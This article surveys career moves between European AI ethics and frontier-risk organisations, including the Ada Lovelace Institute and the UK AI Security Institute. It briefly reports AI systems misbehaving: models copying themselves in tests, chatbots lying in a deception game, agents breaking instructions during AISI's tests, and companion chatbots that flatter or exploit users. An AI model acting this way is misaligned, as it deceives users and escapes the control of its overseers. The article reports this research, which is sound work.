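# Staff Moves Between AI Ethics Organisations and Frontier-Risk Organisations in Europe

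## The two kinds of organisation and what counts as a move between them

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research and advocacy about the dangers of artificial intelligence. People in AI ethics work on harm that AI does to people and groups now, such as welfare systems that discriminate, police cameras that scan every face in a crowd, and automated decisions with nobody to appeal to. People in AI safety try to prevent severe harm from highly capable AI, including harm from deliberate misuse, such as using AI to help build a biological weapon, and from humans losing control of the systems.

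In Europe, AI ethics and frontier risk each have their own think tanks, research institutes and campaign groups, most of them small. Harms-focused organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and AlgorithmWatch, work mainly on AI ethics. Frontier-risk organisations, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI, work mainly on extreme risk from the most capable AI. Nobody appears to have published a census of moves between the two kinds, so the evidence has to come from individual careers, and much depends on what counts as a move.

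### Two traditions

The two fields publish in different places. AI ethics has had two main academic conferences since 2018, one on AI, ethics and society and the other on fairness, accountability and transparency. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its newest work appears as preprints and blog posts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) therefore uses different sources for each field when comparing their literatures. It draws on 1,775 papers from the two ethics conferences, and on 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

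Some terms appeared almost exclusively in either ethics or safety papers. Ethics papers referred to racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and lack of recourse (having no way to contest a decision). Safety papers referred to catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks (hidden triggers planted in a model) and errors on inputs unlike the training data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe AI ethics as long concerned with injustice and tangible harm, and AI safety as mainly anticipatory.

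The difference in timing largely explains the difference in evidence. When a harm has already happened, researchers can find the people affected, so ethics papers use participatory methods, in which those people help shape the research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found such methods almost entirely absent from AI safety. Safety researchers cannot interview victims of a harm that has not happened yet, so they measure what models can do, attack them to see how they fail, and inspect their internal workings. Each group can find the other's evidence thin, since interviews with benefit claimants are of little use for predicting what next year's models will do, and laboratory tests of a model are of little use for establishing whether anyone was hurt.

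Researchers in both fields still share concerns about opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, though often from different angles. With models that anyone can download, for instance, ethics researchers tend to ask who is liable, while safety researchers tend to ask who might misuse them. Either kind of employer could want someone who can audit a model.

### Four organisations

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research, established the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 with partners including the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society and the Wellcome Trust. The institute's *Policy Researcher* advert is for a job in Farringdon, central London. The institute had an average of 26.4 staff in 2025, down from 27.7 the year before, and spent £2.87 million, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report 2025* (2026).

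The Ada Lovelace Institute's stated mission is to make data and AI work for people and society. Its *Strategy 2025-28* (2025) calls AI "sociotechnical", meaning that a technology and its social setting shape each other. A system that passes a laboratory test may therefore still fail in a hospital, and the institute wants to hear from patients and nurses as well as engineers. Its work also extends beyond public services. A recruitment notice for an associate director lists model evaluations, audits and impact assessments among the subjects of the job, and model evaluation is also a standard part of AI safety work.

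AlgorithmWatch has offices in Berlin and Zurich. According to an early version of its website, Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Lorenz Matzat, Matthias Spielkamp and Katharina Anna Zweig founded it as an initiative, and it took the legal form of a non-profit company. Matzat and Spielkamp were journalists. *On our own behalf*, AlgorithmWatch's notice of Matzat's departure, dates from 2023 or later. In it, Spielkamp looks back on the first seven years, which puts the start at about 2016 or 2017. An undated list in AlgorithmWatch's *Media resources* names 27 team members, including fundraisers and office staff.

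AlgorithmWatch has a broad idea of harm. Its *Vision, Mission & Values* covers discrimination, surveillance, authoritarianism, concentrated power and the use of natural resources. Its staff campaign, build tools to analyse automated decisions, and publish investigations, including a recent one on its website about the effect of face recognition on demonstrators in Georgia. They will engage with anyone, including companies, who shows "genuine goodwill towards solving problems".

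The Centre for Long-Term Resilience was founded in 2020 and is based in Whitehall, London's government quarter. Its *About* page describes extreme risks as high-impact threats with global reach, such as pandemics engineered with AI, the handover of important decisions to AI, and major accidents in critical infrastructure run by AI. The centre gives policymakers advice they can act on, and it works on biosecurity as well as AI.

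The Centre for Long-Term Resilience says it draws inspiration from the academic study of global catastrophic and existential risk, private-sector risk management, and some ideas from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the problems on which extra effort would do the most good. It also names social justice, which one might have expected only from an AI ethics organisation. Its *Our Team* page listed eleven staff in May 2024. By July 2026, its *Biosecurity Fellowship Manager* (2026) notice described it as an employer of 21 to 50 people.

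SaferAI is a French non-profit that promotes AI risk management, especially for extreme risks. In a recruitment notice, it called itself an early-stage organisation and described its work on technical standards for the EU AI Act and on a system for rating AI companies' risk management. The notice probably dates from 2024, since it refers to a newly formed American consortium on AI safety. The founder has since moved to the board, according to the OECD's expert profile *Siméon Campos*, and a second profile, *Henry Papadatos*, names Papadatos as managing director. SaferAI borrows much of its approach from industries that already manage serious hazards. As a result, its evidence is often about companies' procedures, which sets it somewhat apart from laboratory work on AI safety.

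The labels describe only each organisation's main work, because sorting organisations by every topic they touch would put most of them in both groups. For example, the *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* page on 80,000 Hours' job board for high-impact careers includes "unethical uses of AI" in the centre's remit, and the Ada Lovelace Institute plans research on advanced AI assistants and agents.

### The quarrel over the pause letter

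In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months, citing potentially catastrophic effects on society. Some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers working on the social risks of AI. They argued that the letter focused on speculative dangers and disregarded harm the industry was already causing.

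The exchange made a disagreement among specialists visible to the public. In 2024, *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, argued that the picture of two hostile camps was in many ways false but still affected how far people trusted one another and could work together. One remedy it proposed was the "surprising validator", a person who speaks up when they agree with the other side. Someone who has worked on both sides seems well placed to do that.

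Even in 2023, the two sides of the disagreement did not exactly match the two kinds of organisation. Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told TIME that she almost worried that attention to extreme risks had gone too far, and that inequality, disinformation and concentrated power were getting too little attention. She had co-written a paper arguing against dividing AI's risks into near-term and long-term ones.

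By 2026, AI ethics and AI safety researchers usually did not engage with each other's positions or concerns, at least in the research literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score each paper from 1 to 4 both on how directly it engaged with the other field's positions and on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They found that 95.4% of the papers scored low on both. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 combined the two sets of concerns without discussing the other field's positions, 59 did both, and 32 confronted the other field outright. Confrontation was rare in both fields but more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%).

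The 95.4% figure should be read with caution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, yet they label a paper on error rates in face recognition "disengaged" because it never mentions AI safety. Most specialist papers in any subject would get the same label from a test like this. In the first round of human checks, the two researchers' scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they had read the model's explanations and revised some of their own scores. The collection stops in July 2025, includes papers that were already years old by then, and is not limited to Europe. It does show that open hostility in print is unusual, and that serious joint work is nearly as unusual.

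Outside the journals, relations look polite and somewhat distant. In 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute judged several popular narratives about AI incomplete, including the belief that it is an existential threat, the hope of an ever-present AI companion and the view that it is a trivial novelty. The two kinds of organisation also cooperate to some extent. SaferAI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, co-hosted a workshop in Brussels for more than fifty people to press for civil society to have a role in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A newer body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, has both fields in its name, and Purdue University's *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* page describes its purpose as connecting experts from universities, policy groups, civil society and industry.

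### Direct moves, indirect moves and temporary crossings

None of that cooperation required anyone to change jobs. Three kinds of career event do involve crossing over, and they deserve different weights.

A direct move is a job in one kind of organisation followed immediately by a job in the other, such as a hypothetical researcher leaving AlgorithmWatch for SaferAI. This is the strongest sign that people can move between the two fields, because the new employer hired someone whose latest experience came from the other field. An indirect move includes a job in government, a university or a company in between. The first job's contribution is then hard to judge, because the person may have been hired for their three years in a ministry, for example. A temporary crossing is a fellowship, a secondment or a commissioned piece of work for the other kind of organisation. It brings people from the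 two fields into contact, but they return to their own field afterwards.

For these definitions to work, some bodies must stay outside both groups. The most important is the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. Much of its research would suit a frontier-risk organisation, but it is part of the state, and it looks for people who want their technical work to affect policy directly, according to a London advert in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* listing.

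Classifying AISI as part of government rather than as a frontier-risk organisation changes the results. Someone who goes from the Ada Lovelace Institute to AISI has moved into government, and if they then take a job at a frontier-risk organisation, they have made an indirect move. If AISI were classified as a frontier-risk organisation, going there from the Ada Lovelace Institute would be a direct move. People also join AISI after frontier-risk programmes. The *Annual Report 2025* of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation founded in Oxford, lists AISI among the destinations of people who had been through GovAI's programmes. People from both fields can therefore become colleagues at AISI without either kind of organisation hiring from the other.

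Demos, a British think tank, is outside simply because it works on democracy and public policy at large, and AI is one subject among many. University centres are harder to place because academics have some freedom to choose their own questions and universities group unlike subjects together. Knowing that someone worked at such a centre is therefore not enough to tell which field they worked in. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, for example, is as close to the origins of AI safety as any European body, yet it belongs to the wider Institute for Technology and Humanity, whose name heads the University of Cambridge's job advert *Research Assistant/Associate* (2026).

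### How to count, and what the count misses

A staff member counts as having moved if their public biography names an earlier job at an organisation of the other kind, even if they worked elsewhere in between. The share of staff who moved, among those whose biographies name an earlier employer, is more useful than a raw count, which means little without knowing how many careers were checked. Temporary moves are recorded separately and excluded from the total.

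In a hypothetical organisation with 20 staff, twelve have usable biographies, and two of those twelve used to work for the other kind of organisation. The share is 2 in 12, or about 17%. If one more of the twelve had made that move, it would be 3 in 12, or 25%. The eight people without usable biographies create even more uncertainty. The true share could be anywhere from 2 in 20 (10%), if none of them moved, to 10 in 20 (50%), if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the published biographies alone cannot rule them out. With numbers this small, it is better to report "2 in 12" than a percentage.

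Real biographies also call for judgement. AlgorithmWatch's *Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann (he/him)* page says that before becoming head of policy he worked on digital rights and surveillance at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, and earlier at the Centre for Internet and Human Rights. He clearly counts in the denominator but not as an arrival. AlgorithmWatch's biography of Angela Müller, who runs the Swiss organisation, is less complete. It names the Swiss foreign ministry as a former employer but mentions "a civil society think tank" without identifying it. Her biography is still usable because it names one employer, but the think tank has to be recorded as unknown rather than guessed.

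A count of moves between the two kinds of organisation based on public pages is more likely to be too low than too high. Organisations take leavers off their team pages, so a person who left the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for a harms-focused organisation in 2022 would be missing from the Centre's 2024 list. The move would show up only if the new employer published a biography that mentioned the old job. Biographies also tend to leave out short jobs, which would include many fellowships and secondments.

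Directors get long biographies, press profiles and entries on expert lists, while a junior researcher may get only a name and a job title. Senior people have also had more years to move between the two kinds of organisation, so a sample weighted towards them could overstate how much the staff as a whole have moved, and it will be a poor guide to early-career moves.

A count of zero moves would not prove that a barrier exists. These employers hire a handful of people a year, from a labour market that includes every ministry, university and technology company in Europe. Even if they had no preference between applicants from the two fields, some could easily go years without hiring anyone from the other field.

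## From the Ada Lovelace Institute to the UK AI Security Institute

Andrew Strait and Elliot Jones both worked on AI model testing at the Ada Lovelace Institute, and both seem to have moved from there to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Neither counts as a move to a frontier-risk organisation, because AISI is part of the state. Their careers still show which skills from a harms-focused organisation are useful to a body that tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities.

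### Two careers

Strait came to Ada from industry. According to his Ada Lovelace Institute profile, he was a legal operations specialist at Google, where he developed moderation policies on data protection, hate speech, terrorist content and child safety. He then became an ethics and policy researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he managed internal ethics initiatives and outside partnerships. As an associate director at Ada, he ran its work on emerging technology and industry practice, which ranged from public participation in commercial AI laboratories to predicting people's health from their genes.

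He moved to AISI in 2025. The clearest public record of the new job is *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), a technical paper he co-wrote with 21 others. It gives AISI as his affiliation.

Jones came from the think tank Demos, where he had worked on online disinformation, advertising transparency and the Online Safety Bill. At Ada he led research on contact-tracing apps, vaccine passports and the recommendation systems of public broadcasters. His Ada Lovelace Institute profile also mentions a summer fellowship at GovAI in 2022. Some of his writing for Ada concerns events of 2020, such as the failure of the algorithm that graded A-level exams, so the fellowship probably fell in the middle of his time there. That would make it a temporary crossing. He later concentrated on the evaluation and use of foundation models, especially in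 public services, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Elliot Jones* page. (Foundation models are general-purpose models that other organisations adapt for their own products.)

Jones's next job is less certain. Copies of his social media profile describe him as a research scientist at AISI, but an AISI study from March 2026 thanks "Elliot Jones and Andrew Walters (Bank of England)" for joint work. The bracket could cover Walters alone, but the next two people on the list share one bracket for AISI, which suggests that Jones was at the Bank by then. *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) credits more than sixty AISI contributors and omits Jones, but it also omits Strait, so the omission proves little. Jones probably did move to AISI, but he may already have left.

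### What they studied at Ada

Evaluating a model means testing what it can do and how it fails. Testers often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke the model into harmful behaviour. AISI runs such tests on leading companies' models, often before release. Ada's researchers examined how much anyone could conclude from the tests.

Their main study was the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which Jones's profile lists among his work. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the researchers reviewed the literature and spoke to experts from model developers, testing companies, academic laboratories and civil society. They concluded that evaluations are useful but cannot alone determine whether the products and services that use a model are safe.

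Better benchmarks would help, but testing a model cannot fully show how a product built on it will perform. Suppose a developer shows that its model refuses to explain how to make a weapon. That result is of little help to a hospital that wants to know whether the same model summarises patients' notes correctly. The hospital will also add its own instructions, records and staff, and any of these can introduce errors that a test of the model alone would not catch.

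The researchers also had to learn some of AI safety's ideas. An appendix covers responsible scaling policies, in which companies tie decisions about developing and releasing models to evaluation results. They also had practice working to an official brief. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Evaluation of foundation models* page says that a research programme of the Department for Culture, Media and Sport funded the project through UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body. It adds that UK Research and Innovation's initial hypotheses and requests shaped the work. When the report came out in July 2024, Ada called evaluation an urgent priority for governments worldwide, according to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*.

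In May 2024 Ada published *Safety first?*, a blog post on AISI's role within a wider British system for governing AI. Strait's profile lists the post among his work. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* summarises a 2024 argument by Davies, Strait and Birtwistle of Ada, apparently from this post, that red-teaming and benchmarking are easy to manipulate. For example, a developer that knows a benchmark's questions can train a model on the answers, which raises the score without making the model safer.

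AISI does not declare any system safe, and it keeps some details of its tests confidential to make manipulation harder, as All Tech Is Human notes. A worrying test result protects nobody unless someone can act on it, but AISI has no basis in legislation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that if a company refuses to provide a model before release, no mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public.

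Strait had similar doubts about companies' own risk management. While at Ada, he told MIT Sloan Management Review that he strongly disagreed that organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI. He said that there were no clear and consistent practices, that the organisations trying any were mostly well-resourced ones, and that it was unclear whether these practices meaningfully reduced risk. SaferAI, a frontier-risk organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, asks much the same questions.

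If tests before release cannot establish whether a product is safe, someone has to monitor it after release. Ada also studied this kind of monitoring, and it was the part of its research closest to the work AISI was about to start.

### AISI's work on people and society

The AI Security Institute is much larger than the Ada Lovelace Institute. It reports funding of £66 million a year, about 23 times what Ada spent in 2025, and has more than a hundred technical staff. Its leaders have come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the intelligence agency GCHQ.

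The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the new body the job of studying the most advanced AI, so that progress would not surprise the country. Much of AISI's work is still what one would expect of a frontier-risk organisation. But the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists six areas of risk, and only three are standard subjects of AI safety: cyber attacks, dangerous uses of science, and AI systems that escape human control. The other three are crime, human influence and societal resilience.

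Societal Resilience was new in 2025. The team studies how people and organisations actually use AI, partly through interviews, case studies and field observation, and pays particular attention to sectors where people meet AI without being able to control it or consent to it. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* gave the team's priorities:

- overreliance on AI for critical decisions, such as those in running an energy grid
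- emotional dependence on chatbots and AI companions
- fraud and other crime
- instability in financial markets as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with other software) deal with one another

The team also has an interest in jobs, education, healthcare and justice. Most of this would be familiar to someone from Ada.

The Human Influence researchers work mainly in the laboratory, with volunteers. In one experimental game, a detective chats with another player to work out their gender, and that player is told either to be honest or to deceive. A chatbot can take either role, so the researchers can measure how well it lies and how well it spots lies. AISI's work on crime is closer to ordinary model testing. Researchers put together requests for help with offences such as embezzlement, reworded them many times and sent them to a range of models. Another model then graded each reply as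 substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the few European employers that study both loneliness and AI self-replication. It reported that over a third of the 2,028 people it surveyed about AI companionship had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. Its researchers also followed an online community for users of one companion app, where negative posts rose sharply during outages and some users described symptoms of withdrawal. The same publication covers tests of whether models can copy themselves, in which success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

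### What carried over

Two pieces of research show Strait's part in AISI's work. One is the March 2026 study that also thanks Jones, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). AI agents can now send emails, edit files and move money, but governments know little about which of these things they are doing. To study this, Stein, who works at AISI and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read information, reason about it or act on the world. Human experts agreed with its labels 78% of the time.

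Tools that let agents act rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the sixteen months. The number of software packages that let agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. AISI has been working with the Bank of England on using the method to watch for financial risks. Stein could count downloads but could not see whether anybody used the tools, and the method misses companies' private tools. Still, it is a way of monitoring AI after release, and Stein thanks Strait for extensive advice throughout the project.

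The other is the paper by Casper and colleagues on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Strait's co-authors include staff of the Center for AI Safety, an American frontier-risk organisation, and Elizabeth Seger of Demos. Casper and colleagues set out sixteen unsolved technical problems. Several concern catastrophic misuse, such as how far filtering training data can keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model. But they also discuss a harm that is already happening, the use of modified image models to produce child sexual abuse material, and they want better ways to trace where models go and how people use them. Strait's experience at Google and Ada was relevant to both points, though the list of 22 authors doesn't show who contributed what.

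Ada's staff learned from their research what laboratory tests miss, and practised gathering evidence from people as well as from machines. AISI's societal teams need both, but they also need engineering skills, which Ada's staff needed less for their reports. AISI's advert for a Societal Resilience job, *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*, lists the programming language Python and PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, among its technologies. A policy researcher from Ada would therefore suit some posts in the team much better than others.

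### The new name and the narrower remit

When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at Ada, objected publicly, saying he was deeply concerned that the new remit excluded bias. This was a serious loss for an organisation focused on harms, since discrimination by automated systems is among the oldest subjects in AI ethics.

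Some on the safety side were uneasy too, for a different reason. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, did not object to the new name, but in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* it warned against looking only at misuse. It compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* criticises the process, counting two shifts of mandate in fifteen months and attributing the change of scope to politics rather than technical judgement.

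AISI's research since then supports Ada's worry more than the Center for AI Policy's. Its six risk areas of May 2025 leave out bias but still include loss of control. Yet its societal work grew after the change of name, which suggests that "security" did not mean only espionage and hacking. That work's place at AISI may be less certain now, since none of the fifteen blog posts AISI published between 7 July and 26 October 2026 was mainly about persuasion, wellbeing or fraud. They dealt with cyber security, biology, testing methods and agents that broke their instructions, including in an incident during AISI's own tests. But the blog is only a rough guide to the work of more than a hundred researchers, and a serious incident would displace other subjects for a while anyway.

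### Whether this is a crossing

On a strict count, Strait's move does not qualify as one between an AI ethics organisation and a frontier-risk organisation, because he went from a company to a harms-focused organisation and then to government. Jones took much the same path, but came from a think tank instead of a company. His summer at GovAI is the only move between the two types of organisation in either career.

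The strict count could be incomplete, though, because AISI chooses its subjects as a frontier-risk organisation would. It asks whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and whether the most advanced AI makes it worse. Some of its researchers also come from the frontier-risk side. Bill Anderson-Samways, for example, is a senior researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, and is seconded part-time to AISI, according to IAPS's *Bill Anderson-Samways* page. Konstantin Sietzy, who leads the research unit responsible for societal impacts, previously worked on pandemic preparedness and helped set up the safety unit of the EU's AI Office, according to AIDAQ's *Konstantin Sietzy* page. Someone who joins AISI from Ada is likely to have colleagues who learned about AI risk quite differently.

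In a move from Ada to AISI, the subject matter changes more for some harms than for others. An algorithm that wrongly flags benefit claimants as fraudsters would be central to Ada's work, but AISI would probably leave it alone, because such systems are often simple and the main complaint is discrimination. A model that can copy itself from one computer to another is central to AISI's work and further from Ada's. Either organisation could work on a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm. Strait's known work at AISI is mostly on harms that either organisation could study, with some on frontier risks.

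His move is good evidence that a government body concerned with frontier risk will hire from a harms-focused organisation, even someone who had criticised its methods in print the year before. It is much weaker evidence that SaferAI or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would do the same. Neither has a large team studying emotional dependence or fraud for such a person to join, and both have far fewer posts, so they would find it harder to spare one.

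### The cost to Ada

AISI can absorb a new researcher with little change, but one departure from Ada removes almost 4% of its staff, and Strait was in charge of a whole area of its work. The move also takes a potential critic out of public debate, because civil servants have little room to criticise government policy openly, whereas Ada was free to attack the new remit in February 2025.

Ada advertised Strait's former post in spring 2025 and again in winter 2025–26, along with a plan to bring in technical fellows. The second advert does not prove that the first search failed or that the post was empty in between. Two departures, one of them to an uncertain destination, are too few to establish where Ada's staff usually go when they leave.

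Ada continued the work, and in May 2026, about a year after the first advert, it published a report on how to measure whether public sector AI governance is working. Its researchers found limited evidence that current methods of checking AI systems are effective, and heavy reliance on organisations' self-assessments, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026). Strait had made nearly the same complaint about companies while he was at Ada.

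## From frontier-risk research to Demos and the Ada Lovelace Institute

Elizabeth Seger and Jamie Bernardi both spent time at GovAI, a frontier-risk organisation, and later worked on subjects that a harms-focused organisation might well have chosen, but neither took a job at one. Seger went to Demos, the think tank where Elliot Jones had worked before joining the Ada Lovelace Institute, and Bernardi wrote an article for Ada as an independent researcher.

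### Seger at GovAI and Demos

Seger's Cambridge doctorate in the philosophy of science was about trust in healthcare applications of AI, a subject that would have suited the Ada Lovelace Institute. At GovAI she worked on how openly companies should share their models. She then moved to Demos, where she became director of digital policy, and an article from February 2026 still lists Demos as her employer. She has since joined the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), a think tank that also advises governments. TBI lists her subjects as democratic resilience, cyber security and open-source policy.

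Seger made neither a direct nor an indirect move. An indirect move has to end at a harms-focused organisation, and Demos and TBI are general think tanks that belong to neither group. This result depends heavily on how one classifies Demos, because its digital team works largely on harms that are already happening, such as disinformation. If that team counted as a harms-focused organisation in its own right, Seger's move would be direct. GovAI lists her as an affiliate, so she has also kept ties to her old field.

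One idea she took with her was that companies and campaigners use the phrase "democratising AI" for quite different things. In *Democratising AI*, written while she was at GovAI, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) separated four meanings: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, spreading its profits more widely, and giving more people a say in how it is governed. These goals can conflict. A company that lets anyone download its model opens up development, but if its executives make that decision alone, nobody else gains a say, including people who might be harmed by others' use of the model. Seger and colleagues argue that democratic governance matters most because it is how conflicts among the other three should be settled.

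The distinction is useful to both fields. AI ethics researchers have long objected to a few companies controlling AI, and open models can look like the remedy. Many AI safety researchers worry that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. Someone who accepts the four meanings can want wider control over AI without wanting every model released. Seger kept working on the subject after leaving GovAI, and at Demos she co-wrote the paper on open-weight models with Andrew Strait and others.

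### Epistemic security

Seger's other main subject is epistemic security. Seger's Demos report *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026) defines it as a society's collective ability to produce and use reliable information. In an emergency, people need such information to decide whether to evacuate, withdraw cash or stay at home.

For the report, Demos and a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute brought together 30 experts in September 2025 to work through four imaginary crises. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes one of them, a run on British banks. Hostile states spread exaggerated but plausible stories about the banks over a long period. Small, real thefts from accounts then come to light, and the stories present them as proof of a cover-up. Deepfakes of trusted financial figures add to the panic, and banking systems buckle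 under the withdrawals. When one bank needs help from the Treasury, people take this as confirmation that the system is collapsing.

Part of this has a precedent. In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent. Seger suggests that the only reason the full crisis has not happened is that the right factors have not yet coincided. This claim is hard to test, since it fits a year without a bank run as well as a year with one.

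Epistemic security covers harms that concern both fields. A national financial collapse is the kind of event that frontier-risk organisations plan for. The Southport riots of 2024, which Seger also discusses, immediately harmed particular groups. Official information about a violent attack came late, false stories about the attacker spread in the meantime, and Muslim and migrant communities suffered the violence that followed. AI is only part of the problem in either case. The experts found seven areas where government should act, of which only one is managing AI risks. The others include local news, media literacy and emergency procedures for online platforms.

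The idea probably came to Demos from Cambridge rather than from GovAI. None of the publications on Seger's GovAI page is mainly about epistemic security, and the online magazine Tech Policy Press describes her as an affiliate of a Cambridge project on AI's effects on information and democracy. Seger writes that similar exercises by the report's authors anticipated communication failures during the Covid-19 pandemic, so some of them were using the approach well before Demos took it up.

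In February 2025, Demos (2025) published *Epistemic Security 2029*, whose recommendations to the government included clarifying responsibility for epistemic security and protecting election candidates from intimidation. The same year, it launched the Epistemic Security Network to coordinate the work of civil society groups. TBI credits Seger as a co-founder of the network. Hannah Perry, who led the launch, is now interim director of Demos's digital team, according to Tech Policy Press, so the work still has a leader who knows it after Seger's departure.

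### Bernardi and societal adaptation

Bernardi started closer to the centre of AI safety. He co-founded BlueDot Impact, an education charity, and ran its introductory course on AI safety. He held a fellowship at GovAI in early 2024, then another at IAPS, the American think tank that has seconded a researcher to AISI. His Ada Lovelace Institute profile lists him as an independent researcher. Ada published his article on AI companions in January 2025, but he did not join the staff, so this counts as a temporary crossing.

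At GovAI he had worked on what to do when safeguards fail. Most proposals for making advanced AI safer involve changing the models or restricting who can use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why this will not be enough. First, as training gets cheaper, more people will be able to build risky models than any government could supervise. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Second, users can remove or get around many safeguards. Third, restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. For example, blocking a model from discussing virology also stops medical students from using it to study the subject.

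Adaptation means taking the technology as given and changing the world around it so that it does less damage. Bernardi's newsletter post *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares this to road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, partly because of seatbelts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving, even though the number of vehicles kept growing.

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation can interrupt any of the last three steps, through measures they call avoidance, defence and remedy respectively. One of their examples is election manipulation.

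| Step | What happens | What society can do |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Someone makes fake videos of a politician | Avoidance: criminalise election interference; make social media users prove they are human |
| Initial harm | Voters come to believe something false | Defence: warn the public; label authentic footage; detect AI-made content |
| Impact | The result departs from what voters want, and unrest may follow | Remedy: investigate openly; in extreme cases, rerun the election |

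The measures are only illustrations, but even the most drastic, rerunning an election, has been tried in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia. Bernardi and colleagues want societies to keep assessing new risks, choosing responses and checking whether those responses work, and they call the capacity to do this "resilience".

Much of this would be familiar to people in AI ethics. Bernardi and colleagues observe that work on less advanced AI already relies heavily on adaptation, while work on more advanced AI concentrates on the models, so they are in effect asking AI safety researchers to do more of what AI ethics researchers already do.

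Ada was also interested in resilience before Bernardi and colleagues published their paper in May 2024. The previous month, Jeni Tennison's *AI and Resilience* (2024) described a workshop on the subject, which Ada had organised with a University of Edinburgh programme and at which she spoke. Bernardi and colleagues ask how society can withstand AI, whereas Tennison argued that AI is weakening people's resilience in general by making jobs less secure, removing everyday human contact and putting automated decisions in the way of people who depend on benefits. On this view, the burden of adapting falls most heavily on people with the fewest resources, and it would be better to build AI differently.

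### AI companions

Bernardi's article for Ada, *Friends for sale* (2025), is about digital personas that offer emotional support and ask users personal questions. It put user numbers at more than 150 million for Snapchat's My AI, 25 million for Replika and 660 million for Xiaoice.

The adaptation paper had briefly mentioned companions, suggesting that targeted disinformation might work better on people who trust a personalised one. The article focuses on companions and similarly moves from how people use them to the wider effects. People get used to a friend who is always patient and attentive, which might make ordinary friendships harder. Companions also tend to agree with whatever their users believe, which AI researchers call sycophancy, and across millions of users this might weaken social cohesion.

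The article pays more attention than the paper to companies' motives. Bernardi argues that companion services, much like social media, make money by keeping people engaged, and so may offer what users can't resist rather than what they need. That is a common argument in AI ethics. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about how developers train models. Training usually rewards a model for pleasing people in short conversations, but people then use it for months, and it may have learned to exploit their need for connection. Bernardi's argument might lead a regulator to look first at how companies earn money from companions, while Kirk and colleagues' argument supports changing how models are trained.

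### Gradual disempowerment

Matt Davies has taken up a subject from AI safety without leaving Ada. Alongside his job, he is writing a doctorate at the London School of Economics (LSE) on gradual disempowerment. LSE describes this as the fear that widespread use of AI might weaken the link between human interests and the large systems that coordinate society, such as markets and democratic institutions. For example, a government that relies on workers' taxes has a reason to keep workers content. If AI did most of the work, that reason would be weaker, even if AI systems always followed instructions.

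The phrase comes from AI safety, and Bernardi and colleagues give a similar scenario as another example. Institutions hand decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, the work becomes too complex for people to check, and the institutions use other AI systems to check it. The possible results range from biased decisions in criminal justice, a standard concern of AI ethics, to an existential catastrophe.

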